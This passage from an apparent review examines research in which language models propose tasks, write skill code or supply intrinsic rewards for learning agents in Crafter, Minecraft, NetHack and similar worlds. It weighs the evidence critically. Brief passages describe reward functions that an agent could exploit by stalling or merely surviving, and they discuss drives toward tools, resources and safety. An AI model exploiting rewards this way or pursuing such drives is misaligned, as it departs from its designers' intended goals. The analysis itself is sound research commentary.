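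In AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen, GPT-4 generated the tasks instead of choosing them from a fixed list. Given what the agent could and couldn't yet do, it proposed three new tasks at a time and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The two comparison methods drew their tasks from a program that randomly combined object states in sequences of up to ten. One task combined breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and cutting up some bread. Most of these random tasks were too hard, so the result shows that GPT-4 proposes more suitable tasks than a random generator, but it can't show whether GPT-4's tasks were interesting as well as manageable. Testing that would have required a third comparison method, in which GPT-4 proposed tasks that were merely learnable.

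### The synonym experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tried tasks that differed only in wording. They gave each verb five synonyms, so "collect wood" also appeared as "gather wood", "harvest wood" and so on. The pool then held 90 versions of the interesting tasks and 540 repeats, along with the earlier impossible tasks.

GPT-3 labeled synonymous tasks boring, such as gathering wood when the agent could already collect it. Most people would probably agree, but the agent had no built-in knowledge of English. It received each task as a set of word codes and had to discover by trial that "gather" and "collect" called for the same actions. With the synonyms filtered out, the agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned when tasks were chosen by learning progress alone. It learned 389 when a hand-written rule kept the synonyms in. Zhang and colleagues then added a note to the prompt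 explaining that the agent treated synonymous tasks as completely different. GPT-3's answers changed, and the agent learned 393 tasks.

This is a small example of the mismatch between human and machine learners that worries Herrmann and Schmidhuber. GPT-3's first answer was a reasonable guess about what interests humans but a poor one for this learner. People corrected it with a sentence or two, but first they had to notice the shortfall and work out its cause. Models might catch some of these errors themselves. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both revised their answers when shown the agent's different success rates on synonymous tasks, but Zhang and colleagues give this as sample output and did not train an agent on it.

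### The evidence for human interest

Zhang and colleagues call the hand-written rule in the synonym experiment an oracle. They built one for each of the two worlds with fixed lists, to represent what people would find interesting for the agent to learn. OMNI performed almost as well as the oracle in both worlds, and they conclude that language models capture key aspects of human interest.

No human raters took part, however. The researchers decided which tasks were boring and wrote the oracle to match, so a model that agrees with the oracle agrees with the researchers' view of what the agent should practise. The oracle also tracks usefulness more closely than interest. In BabyAI it counts only tasks with a single instruction as interesting, because the agents never got far enough to need longer ones. In the synonym experiment it counts "gather wood" as interesting to an agent that can already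 collect wood, though few people would.

Every prompt except the kitchen one also gave GPT-3 worked examples. The Crafter prompt opens with three, all showing the same pattern. In one, the agent already knows how to collect wood, and the sample answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting and everything else as interesting, including making three stone swords. GPT-3 could do well by continuing the pattern, whatever it had learned about human interest. The BabyAI examples also state the rule that recombining known instructions is uninteresting and a new action is interesting.

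A further experiment replaced the language model with a much simpler program. The program converted each task description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar descriptions, and treated a task as boring if its group already contained a task from the interesting set. This did as well as GPT-3 in the main Crafter setting, where detecting that "collect 2 wood" resembles "collect wood" doesn't require a model of what people enjoy.

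When Zhang and colleagues added compound tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", agents using GPT-3 clearly outperformed agents that relied on the simpler program. The GPT-3 agents learned 96 tasks, against 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. The simpler program tended to overrate compound tasks, because a long description looks unlike a short one, and to underrate "collect coal", which looks like "collect wood". The result is the paper's best evidence that a language model contributes something of its own, the ability to recognise that a task adds little to what the agent already knows even when the wording is new.

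Recognising redundancy is the part of human interest that Berlyne and Silvia would call novelty. It provides little evidence about the seven drives. An agent that avoids repetition will keep acquiring new skills, but OMNI prompts the model for that directly, and none of the experiments included a choice that could have revealed a preference for tools, resources or safety.

### OMNI-EPIC and tasks written as code

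The kitchen experiment let GPT-4 invent tasks in a fixed world, but in *OMNI-EPIC* a language model also writes the code for the world. Each task is a Python program, written for a physics simulator, that builds the scene, moves its parts, calculates the reward and determines when an attempt ends. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot that can roll, turn and jump.

The archive starts with three seed tasks and grows to include the tasks the robot has learned and those it has failed. In each round, the program picks an archived task at random and retrieves the five most similar learned tasks and the five most similar failed ones. Claude 3 Opus reads them and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting, then turns the description into code. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

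Before training starts, GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. The system needs this second check because the model that proposed the task was given only a small part of the archive. *OMNI-EPIC* compares this process to researchers getting an idea from a few papers and then searching the literature to see whether it is new.

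If the task passes, the robot trains on it for two million steps, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task. A separate function then tests for success. For "run forward", the reward might depend on the robot's speed, while the success function checks only whether the robot has passed a certain point. The robot never trains on the success function, so it has less opportunity to exploit that function. After a failure, the model gets one chance to simplify the scene or change the reward. If the robot still can't do the task, the task enters the archive as a failure, which helps later rounds avoid similar ones.

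### What the OMNI-EPIC runs produced

One long run skipped the training and assumed that the robot would master every task. Variety is easier to produce when no robot has to learn the tasks, and over 200 rounds they moved far from the seeds, which had contained no moving objects. The new tasks included drawbridges, robot football, a search for a person in a two-storey building, and the clean-up of a construction site with a moving bulldozer. The search task gives a small reward for exploring new areas, which suits the task and slightly resembles a drive for information. The clean-up task requires the robot to pick up bricks, which it can't do, and the code counts touching a brick as picking it up.

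Five shorter runs included training. In the run the paper describes most fully, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and later tasks built on earlier ones. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving bridge, the model left the box out of the next bridge tasks. Over 25 tasks, the median success rate was 63.2% for robots that started from earlier policies and 36.8% for robots that started from scratch, though the confidence intervals overlap.

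GPT-4o rejected only one task in that run as uninteresting, so its judgments nearly always matched the other model's. The second check may matter more in a large archive. In a study, fifty people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task, but they were not asked whether the tasks were interesting. Their judgments matched the success function's result 72.7% of the time.

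*OMNI-EPIC* includes the comparison missing from the kitchen experiment. One control used the same archive and the same request for learnable tasks, but its prompt didn't ask for interesting ones and it skipped the second check. The full system produced a wider variety of tasks and more new tasks that the robot solved. One of the two counts of solved tasks relies on a language model to decide which are interesting, so it partly measures the system by its own standard, but the full system also did better on the count that doesn't. Asking for interesting tasks therefore has an effect, which the paper again measures as greater variety.

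When the prompt for interesting tasks left out any mention of what the robot could learn, the robot learned none of the tasks. The altered prompt also included instructions to create rich environments with many objects and terrains, which would make tasks harder, so the omission may not fully explain the failure. Still, the result is consistent with the argument that a language model's sense of interest needs some measure of what the learner can do.

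OMNI-EPIC also has the model write the reward function, whereas the reward in OMNI's Crafter experiments was always +1 for completing the task. The model's preferences can therefore enter the robot's training directly. Many of the published functions give the robot a point for every step it stays on the platform, which rewards survival itself. The model may have copied this bonus from the sample tasks in its prompt, which also include it.

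In one task, the robot must push a cube into a target zone, which earns 10 points and ends the attempt. A robot that stopped just short of the zone would soon earn more than 10 points by staying on the platform. A later version lets the attempt continue after the cube arrives, which removes the incentive to stall. Each robot specialises in one task, so such behaviours don't accumulate in a single general agent, although a robot that starts from an earlier policy could inherit them.

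### From interest to learnability

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC relied on GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) keeps the idea of writing tasks as code but drops the model of interestingness, although two of its authors had worked on OMNI-EPIC. Its system, DiCode, also has a fixed aim, which is to do well at Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter with dungeons and tougher enemies.

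DiCode scores each practice level by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. The program uses this score to choose a level that the agent has largely learned and that hasn't yet led to a manageable variant. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, reads a description of the level and the agent's record, then writes a new variant. The model can change the terrain, the starting equipment and the rules of combat. One early level supplied workstations and extra materials so that the agent could learn to make iron armour. Once the agent did well, the model wrote a version without this help.

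After two billion steps of training, DiCode's agents reached an average return of 48.55 in the real game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of games and gnome archers in 11%, while agents trained by the other methods never defeated either.

When Mitsides and colleagues let DiCode's model choose each level's goal but not change the world, the return fell to 42.82, barely above ordinary training with no curriculum. When the model had no information about the agent or the parent level, the return was 41.12. In Crafter, OMNI's model also only selected goals. OMNI was meant to produce a wide range of skills and DiCode a high score in one game, but the result suggests that choosing tasks is a modest part of what a language model can contribute.

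DiCode's agents still need incentives to follow the curriculum. Craftax rewards simple actions such as collecting resources and eating, and agents tended to pursue these rewards and ignore the level's goal. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's usual return in the real game. The game's own rewards explain why agents collected resources. The armour is just as easy to explain without assuming that agents adopted the language model's interests, because agents that go underground without it tend not to survive long.

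The formula $p(1-p)$ has a weakness much like the noisy-TV problem. If chance alone determines whether the agent succeeds at a level, the success rate can stay near one half forever, and the level keeps scoring near the maximum although the agent learns nothing from it. Mitsides and colleagues suggest adding a measure of learning progress to screen out such levels. They also describe distinguishing useful stepping stones from distractions as an open challenge. OMNI used the language model for this task.

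### Curricula judged from video

All of these systems use success rates and text to describe the agent to the language model. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, argue that this leaves out too much and that the model should watch the agents play, as a sports coach would. In one of their examples, a team in the strategy game StarCraft gains a clear advantage in numbers but then loses to a single enemy. The team's win rate is zero, so a curriculum based on scores might abandon the task. A model that was shown the recording chose to continue with the task, and the team later won about 80% of its games.

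Their method trains a team on one task, records a game and gives the video to VideoLLaMa2-7B, a small model that accepts video as well as text. The model also receives the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, then recommends an interesting next task. A simple text-matching program converts the answer into a valid task name. After 16 tasks, Pantè and colleagues trained each team further on unseen maps. The table shows the final win rates, averaged over five runs.

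| Curriculum | 10 marines against 11 | 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and text | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Text only | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Random tasks | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| No curriculum | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Two curricula based on numerical scores did even worse, with win rates between 0 and 0.04. On the marine map, the first three methods performed too similarly to rank. On the other two maps, video made a large difference, and without it the model's choices were no better than random. This is some evidence against OMNI's approach, although this model is small and was given only a win rate and a list of past tasks.

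Part of the gain could come from the mix of troops. The curricula chosen from video included marines only once, as the starting task, so nearly all of their training involved other troops. The two maps where the method did best use stalkers and zealots. This can't be the whole explanation, because marines appeared in only about 15% of the text-only tasks, and the teams trained on them did badly on the same two maps. Extensive tuning on each map separately beat the video method on two of the three maps, but took about a hundred times as much training per map.

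Pantè and colleagues still use the word "interesting", but in practice they mean a task of the right difficulty for the team at that moment. Their experiments compare curricula with and without video, but they do not test the effect of asking the model for interesting tasks. Every task is also a battle with the same objective, so the model cannot favour exploration, tools or safety.

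## Voyager, a Minecraft agent that chooses its own tasks and stores skills

OMNI and its successors use a language model to choose tasks and then train a separate policy to carry them out. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) skips the training. GPT-4 chooses a task in Minecraft, writes a program to do it, and stores the program if it works. Minecraft has no final goal, but it has a natural order, since a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. This makes it hard to tell whether Voyager succeeds because GPT-4 has a good sense of what is interesting or because it knows the game.

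### From proposed task to stored skill

Each cycle begins with GPT-4 proposing one task. Its prompt contains an instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible, lists of completed and failed tasks, and a description of the agent's situation. At first the description covers only equipment, position, nearby blocks and a few basic items in the inventory. After 15 completed tasks, the prompt also includes health, hunger, the time of day, and background on the game, which the cheaper GPT-3.5 produces by writing questions and answering them.

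Suppose the task is to craft a stone shovel, one of the paper's examples. GPT-3.5 drafts general advice, which Voyager uses to search the skill library. The search compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and returns the five stored programs whose descriptions match best. A second GPT-4 call receives these programs and hand-written functions for basic actions, such as mining a block, and writes a JavaScript function for the task.

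The first version of the program fails in the game because the agent needs two more planks to make sticks. GPT-4 receives its earlier code and a message about the missing planks, then adds a step that mines an acacia log and turns it into planks. If the program had crashed, GPT-4 would also have received the error message.

After each attempt, another GPT-4 call acts as a critic. It compares the task with the agent's state to decide whether the agent has succeeded, and suggests a correction if it hasn't. Once the critic confirms success, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and Voyager stores the program under the embedding of that description. If the fourth version of the code also fails, Voyager adds the task to its list of failures and GPT-4 proposes another, though it can return to the failed task later.

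The critic checks only that a program has worked once. For example, the paper includes a stored program for making planks that first mines a log if the agent has none. After mining the log, the program still uses the empty result of its earlier search for logs, so it would fail. It presumably passed because the agent was already carrying a log.

### An instruction in place of a reward

Voyager does not update any model's weights. In a comparison with earlier Minecraft agents, Wang and colleagues list its rewards as "None". The critic's verdict determines whether Voyager stores a program, but no training process optimizes for that verdict. They still describe the curriculum as driven by curiosity and compare it to novelty search. Voyager's "intrinsic motivation" is therefore an instruction repeated in GPT-4's prompt before every task.

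Changing the instruction should redirect the agent immediately. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) rewrote the curriculum prompt to encourage building, which the original prompt ruled out, but kept the request for novel and interesting tasks. Over 12 runs of 50 iterations, the agent built an average of 2.75 different structures, and it gathered materials mainly for building. Which tasks GPT-4o, the model in this version, treated as interesting seems to have depended on the surrounding instructions. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because *VoyagerVision* also gave the model screenshots, and it could hardly have checked its buildings without them.

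### Results from three runs

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 prompting iterations each. The runs collected 63, 58 and 67 different items. AutoGPT, the strongest of three general-purpose agent programs they adapted to Minecraft, collected 11, 22 and 25. Wang and colleagues put Voyager's advantage over AutoGPT at 3.3 times, and the journal version, *Voyager* (2024), puts it at 3.1. The other two programs never found more than five items in a run. AutoGPT had no curriculum of this kind, no skill library and no critic, so the comparison shows that the whole package works but not which part matters.

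Voyager made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 iterations, its first stone tool after 11 and its first iron tool after 21. AutoGPT needed 92, 94 and 135 iterations. Only one of Voyager's three runs made a diamond tool, at iteration 102, but all three made a full set of iron armour and a shield. The prompt asks for better equipment, so the item lists can't show whether GPT-4 would have favoured tools and protection unprompted.

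In another test, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows how many of three attempts succeeded, with the average number of iterations in brackets. The limit was 50 iterations.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 (19) | 2 (36) | 1 (39) | 0 |
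| Golden sword | 3 (18) | 3 (30) | 1 (30) | 0 |
| Lava bucket | 3 (21) | 3 (27) | 0 | 0 |
| Compass | 3 (18) | 3 (26) | 2 (30) | 0 |

On assigned tasks, the skill library made Voyager faster, but the version without it still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts. GPT-4 broke each task into steps, so these tests did not use the curriculum. Without any stored skills, GPT-4 made a diamond pickaxe in two of the three attempts at that task. When Voyager chose its own tasks, it made a diamond tool in only one of three much longer runs. GPT-4 evidently knew how to reach diamonds, but under the open-ended curriculum Voyager spent much of its time on other tasks.

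### What each ablation isolates

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much the rest depends on it. Wang and colleagues measured each ablation by the number of different items the agent found.

Replacing GPT-4's curriculum with a random one caused the largest drop, cutting the count by 93%. The random curriculum drew its tasks from 101 items that Voyager had obtained in earlier runs, so GPT-4 had already selected every item on the list. Random sampling removed the order, so the agent could be assigned a diamond sword before it had a pickaxe. The 93% drop therefore measures how much it helps to attempt tasks when they are within reach.

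A hand-written curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's. It had ten steps, from collecting three logs to mining one diamond, and could not adapt to the agent's surroundings. But an agent that completed every step would still not collect 60 different items, so this comparison provides little evidence about how well GPT-4 judges which tasks are interesting.

Removing the critic cut the count by 73%. Without it, the agent rewrote every program for a fixed number of rounds without learning whether it had finished the task, so this ablation isolates the value of knowing when to move on. Removing the skill library had little effect early on, but progress levelled off later, when tasks depend on many earlier steps.

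Another ablation kept GPT-4 for the curriculum and the critic but used GPT-3.5 to write the code. The full system found 5.7 times as many items. GPT-4 chose the tasks in both versions, so the number of items depends heavily on programming ability and is a poor measure of how well the curriculum judges interest.

None of these experiments separates GPT-4's judgment of what is interesting from its knowledge of Minecraft's crafting order. When an agent has just made a wooden pickaxe, mining stone is both what a curious player might want to do and what any guide to the game would recommend. Wang and colleagues did not try two experiments that could separate the two. One would offer GPT-4 several tasks that are equally new and equally achievable. The other would compare a prompt that asks for interesting tasks with one that asks only for new and achievable ones, much as *OMNI-EPIC* did with its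 simulated robot.

### Skills that outlast their tasks

Stored programs can call one another. The paper's example program for mining cobblestone first checks for a wooden pickaxe and, if there isn't one, runs the stored program that makes it. A program written for one task can thus be reused in later tasks that GPT-4 had not planned when it proposed the first. Other agents can also use the library, as AutoGPT's four successes in the new world show.

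Storing skills matters for the drive towards self-improvement because interest in a skill tends to fade with mastery. Voyager's curriculum can stop proposing that the agent collect cobblestone after one success because the program for doing so remains in the library. The agent accumulates skills without any continuing preference for them and can use them for later goals, including goals unrelated to curiosity.

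It is less certain how much agents reuse their libraries. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two systems that build libraries for mathematics, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, and found that neither directly reused the tools it had learned. It also warns about ablations that remove too much at once, which applies to Voyager because removing its library takes away both the programs that new code can call and five worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues report that the right skill was among the top five search results 96.5% of the time, but this figure doesn't show whether GPT-4 then used the skill.

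### Skill libraries in 2025 and 2026

*SkillBrew* (2026) credits Voyager with bringing skill libraries to language-model agents. These libraries are now used well beyond games. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) traces them from stored code to web and software agents in 2025, and then to shared packages of written instructions, with some platforms supporting thousands of skills.

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to Voyager's loop. Its agent visits a website, proposes skills that are "novel and reusable", practises them, and turns successful attempts into Python functions. Unlike Voyager, it tests and debugs the functions before relying on them. For example, one function fills in a form that identifies a pill from its markings. After 160 iterations on each site, the library of functions raised the success rate on WebArena, a set of simulated websites,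 by a relative 31.8%. Functions written by a stronger model raised a weaker model's success rate by up to 54.3%.

Self-written skills can also lower performance. *SkillsBench* (2026) had three commercial agents write their own skills before starting a task, and they scored 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Human-curated skills added 18 to 25 points. Repeated improvement seems to make self-written skills useful. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 60.7% for skills that its system optimised automatically, against 56.4% for human-curated skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for plain self-written ones. These results make Voyager's rule of storing a program only after it has worked look sensible.

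Large skill libraries also need pruning, but Voyager's algorithm only adds skills. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how reliable and useful each skill has been and removes those that don't help. Pruning is difficult when the model is also learning, because a skill may become unnecessary once the model has absorbed it. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that existing systems can't identify what a single skill contributes or whether the model still needs it.

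Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, brought back trained weights and numerical rewards. They point out that Voyager depends on Mineflayer, a 13,000-line interface that handles low-level actions. In their system, a language model writes each skill as a small program that gives a reward when the agent meets a condition, such as holding a stone pickaxe. The program also lists the earlier skills the agent needs. Reinforcement learning then trains a single policy on these rewards. A skill enters the archive only if a copy of the agent improves at it by at least five percentage points during a trial.

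In Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter, the resulting agents had a median success rate of 94.8% across 22 achievements, compared with 15.8% for OMNI and 8.1% for ELLM. Their skills were also useful for mining diamonds, a goal nobody had set during discovery. The agents mined a diamond in 16% of attempts at first, and in 63% after further training focused on the diamond skills already in the archive and their prerequisites.

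The same agents made an iron pickaxe in 95% of attempts but never completed the achievement for waking up after sleep, which ELLM's agents managed 85% of the time. This fits the prediction that a foundation model's judgments of interestingness help agents learn to make tools more than they help them learn to survive, but there are more mundane explanations. The prompt specifies skills that can serve as steps towards several others, which favours making pickaxes over sleeping. Bornemann and colleagues also tested each achievement with whichever stored skill had the most similar name, so a zero may mean only that the archive held no good match. The agents also scored zero on placing a stone, which has little to do with survival.

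### Tests of the curriculum's judgment

None of the papers on these later systems tested the effect of choosing tasks for interestingness separately, and most of the systems no longer use that criterion. The judge in *CODE-SHARP* selects skills for correctness, feasibility and novelty. Bornemann and colleagues checked how often it accepted duplicates and faulty programs, but they did not run the system without it. *DAEDALUS* (2026) chooses tasks that expose failures the agent can learn to overcome. *AutoSkill* (2026) builds its skills from users' recurring requests, so it doesn't need its own curriculum.

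Two experiments compared a language model's choice of tasks with a simpler rule. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) trained agents on the same goals in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in three orders. Agents mastered 18 skills when people had ordered the goals by difficulty, 16.3 when a language model had, and 16.7 when the order was random, over three runs each. Random order reduced performance far less than in Voyager, probably because these agents kept cycling through the goals and could return to ones that had been too hard. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) compared a language model's selection with a rule that temporarily skips any task after three successes or three failures in a row. The rule did about as well on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps. The language model did slightly better on GitLab tasks, at 84.2% against 81.8%, because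 it could recognise when unreliable grading made a task look harder than it was. In both experiments, the model chose from a fixed list, based on what would help the agent learn.

Bornemann and colleagues came closer to separating a model's judgment of what is interesting from its knowledge of the game when they withheld Craftax's source code from the model that writes the skills. The model relied on Minecraft's crafting recipes instead, which differ from those in Craftax, and never produced a working skill for making iron tools or mining diamonds. The average success rate fell from 73% to 62%. There is no evidence that the model stopped preferring better tools, but it had the wrong recipe for making them. Voyager's GPT-4 had an advantage because people have written about Minecraft in great detail.

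The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) worked with computer files rather than in a game, and it could set its own tasks. It solved them well but repeated any task it had failed to record as finished. Its choices also followed common patterns in the model's training data, and those patterns may not reflect what people find interesting.

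## Training experiments in which a language model rewards or selects states

OMNI and Voyager use a language model to choose tasks. Other systems use the model's judgments of what happens in the game as the agent's reward. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever the model favours, so the model's preferences should affect these agents most. However, few of these systems prompt the model to judge what is interesting.

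ELLM, from Du and colleagues, is an early example. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack using a language model's preferences between game events. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor, ONI, which collects the model's judgments during training. Intelligent Go-Explore, from Lu and colleagues, gives no reward but uses a model to pick the states from which to explore. *SENSEI* (2025) does give a reward and works from images. The table shows what each model decides.

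| System | What the model sees | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| ELLM in Crafter | A description of the scene | "the best actions the player can take" |
| ELLM in Housekeep, a household simulator | An object and a possible place for it | Whether the object belongs there |
| Motif | Two game messages | Which is "most likely to make some progress towards the goal" |
| ONI | One game message | Whether it is "helpful or unhelpful" for progress towards the goal |
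| Intelligent Go-Explore, choosing a state | The archive | Which state is "the most promising" |
| Intelligent Go-Explore, filtering the archive | The archive and a new state | Whether the new state is "interestingly new" |
| SENSEI | Two images | Which is more interesting |

Only the systems in the last two rows prompt the language model to judge interest. ELLM prompts it for good moves, and Motif and ONI prompt it to judge progress in a game with a known goal. These three systems train agents on a model's judgments of what is worth doing, which overlaps with interest but is closer to usefulness.

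### ELLM

ELLM rewards an agent for doing what a language model suggests. In Crafter, the suggestions come from OpenAI's Codex model. SentenceBERT, a small language model, converts the caption $c$ of the agent's latest action and each suggested goal $g_i$ into lists of numbers, $E(c)$ and $E(g_i)$. The reward depends on how similar they are:

$$\Delta(c,g_i)=\frac{E(c)\cdot E(g_i)}{\|E(c)\|\,\|E(g_i)\|},\qquad r=\begin{cases}\max_i \Delta(c,g_i) & \text{if this exceeds } T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

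An action whose caption matches a goal word for word earns a reward of 1. The threshold $T$ prevents reward for loosely related actions, and its best value depends on the captions. Du and colleagues lowered it to 0.5 when they replaced fixed labels such as "chop tree" with freer sentences from a trained captioner. That captioner mislabeled chopping grass as collecting a sapling, so the agent never got the reward for chopping grass.

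ELLM also drops any suggestion that the agent has already carried out in the same episode. Without this rule, agents learned to repeat a few easy goals. Codex receives only the current scene and inventory, so the rule, rather than the model, pushes the agent towards novelty.

Du and colleagues made Crafter harder to explore by replacing its all-purpose "do" action with verb-noun combinations. This gave the agent 260 possible actions, many of them absurd, such as drinking a skeleton. ELLM's agents unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode without receiving the game's own reward. Agents trained with an oracle that rewarded every sensible goal unlocked 9, and agents trained with three novelty methods unlocked fewer than 3. One of those methods rewarded each combination once per episode, whether or not it was sensible. It shared ELLM's novelty rule but lacked the model's suggestions,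 so its poor result is good evidence that the suggestions helped.

About 65% of the suggestions were sensible and achievable. Roughly a third of the rewarded goals made no sense, because an agent could collect the reward by attempting an action in front of the right object. Six of the ten sensible actions that were rewarded also appeared in the prompt's sample answers. Du and colleagues tried another prompt with a single example and longer instructions, which told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft and favour things the agent hadn't done. The share of sensible suggestions fell to 34%, but the agents explored about as well as before.

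Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, a tool that mining requires and almost any player would want, so the agents got no reward for learning to make one. Du and colleagues attribute such gaps to missing knowledge of the game.

In Housekeep, a robot has to move five misplaced objects to places that people had judged suitable in a survey. An OpenAI model classified each pairing of an object and a place as suitable or unsuitable. Over four sets of objects, it rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. ELLM's agents placed more objects correctly than the comparison agents in three of the four sets. Their lead was largest in the two sets where the model accepted most of the right places. This experiment tests the model's judgments of where objects belong, which have little to do with interestingness.

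Du and colleagues also trained agents that couldn't see the list of suggested goals. In Crafter, these agents explored about as well as those that could, which suggests that the policy had learned the language model's preferences. But when Du and colleagues continued training the Crafter agents on a particular task, the agents often lost earlier skills almost at once, including moving around to reach objects. A likely cause was the sudden drop in reward, which made familiar actions look like mistakes. The researchers got better results by training a new agent and taking half of its random exploratory moves from the old policy, which they left unchanged. With this method, ELLM was the only approach that achieved some success on every downstream task.

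### How Motif turns preferences into reward

NetHack shows a short text message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of its screens. Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from agents that were learning to maximise the game's score. They had Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, compare 500,000 pairs of messages. By default, they instructed the model to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. The model could also answer that neither message was better.

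A small network learns to give each message $m$ a score $r_\phi(m)$ that reproduces these preferences. It treats the chance that the model prefers the first of two messages as

$$P_\phi[m_1\succ m_2]=\frac{e^{r_\phi(m_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(m_1)}+e^{r_\phi(m_2)}}.$$

The loss for a pair is $-\log P_\phi$ of the message the language model chose. If the network scores two messages 2 and 0, it gives the first an 88% chance of being chosen. The loss is then 0.13 if the language model chose the first and 2.13 if it chose the second. For a tie, the loss is the average of $-\log P_\phi$ over the two messages, which is lowest when their scores are equal.

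After normalising the scores, Klissarov and colleagues turn them into the reward that the agent receives:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m)\ge\epsilon]\;\frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{3}}.$$

The first factor sets every score below the median, $\epsilon$, to zero, which removes some of the noise in the model's judgments. $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. The agent receives the full reward the first time a message appears, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third. The total reward from one message in an episode never exceeds about 1.2 times its first reward.

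### Separating the count from the judge

Llama 2 compares two messages without information about which the agent has already seen, so it can't judge novelty. Motif favours new events because it divides the reward by $N(m)^3$. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count, agents got stuck in endless loops. The model had favoured messages about armour and weapons, but the agents couldn't use those objects in this version of the game.

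They also tested a version that kept the count but replaced the judge's ratings with a value of 1 for every message. This version wasn't competitive with Motif either. The judge adds a guess about which events lead to progress. It gave some of its highest ratings to messages about opening a door, finding a hidden passage and moving a boulder out of the way. A count alone would reward the agent only once it reached the new room, whereas Motif already rewards opening the door, which shortens the chain of actions that the agent has to connect with a later reward.

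A later experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that a much cruder reward can work nearly as well as Motif's. They rewarded agents for messages whose words resembled a sentence about raising the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. They measured this resemblance with simple word vectors instead of a language model, and kept the same count-based penalty for repeated messages. Agents trained this way matched Motif or came close on the main tasks, but without the penalty their success rate was zero on all three tasks tested. Much of Motif's success may therefore require only a rough measure of which messages are relevant and a strong penalty for repetition.

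The crude word-based reward failed when the instructions became more complicated. One goal was to collect gold without killing monsters, and another was the reverse. The word-based reward produced nearly identical agents for both goals, while rewards from ONI's language model produced agents that behaved differently.

The count also biases the reward toward gold, because it appears to treat messages with different wording as different, and NetHack reports the exact number of gold pieces picked up. An agent that finds three gold pieces and then four would get the full reward both times, but an agent that opens two doors would get much less for the second. Some of an agent's tendency to collect gold could therefore come from the count and not from the language model.

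### What Motif's agents did

Agents trained only on Motif's reward achieved higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. This is less surprising given that the default prompt asked the model to favour a high score and named three ways to get one, and that the messages came from agents trained on the score. Agents still performed well when Klissarov and colleagues removed the hint from the prompt, so the model could identify much of what counts as good play without it, though scores were significantly higher with the hint.

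On two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded. Adding a standard novelty bonus didn't help, but Motif's agents made substantial progress. On the easiest version, which required reaching only the second level, Motif's agents learned faster but ended up performing worse than agents trained with the novelty bonus.

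Agents trained only on the game's score hurried down to deeper levels, where monsters are more dangerous, and died sooner. Those trained only on Motif's reward stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Agents trained on both rewards used their better fighting skills to go deeper, which shortened their lives.

Klissarov and colleagues describe the behaviour of agents trained only on Motif's reward as tailored for survival, but this doesn't show that the language model's preferences favoured survival for its own sake. An agent that dies can't earn any more reward in that episode. Motif also discards the lowest scores, so an agent usually has something to gain from living longer and little to lose. Almost any reward of this kind gives an agent a reason to stay alive, whatever the model's preferences are.

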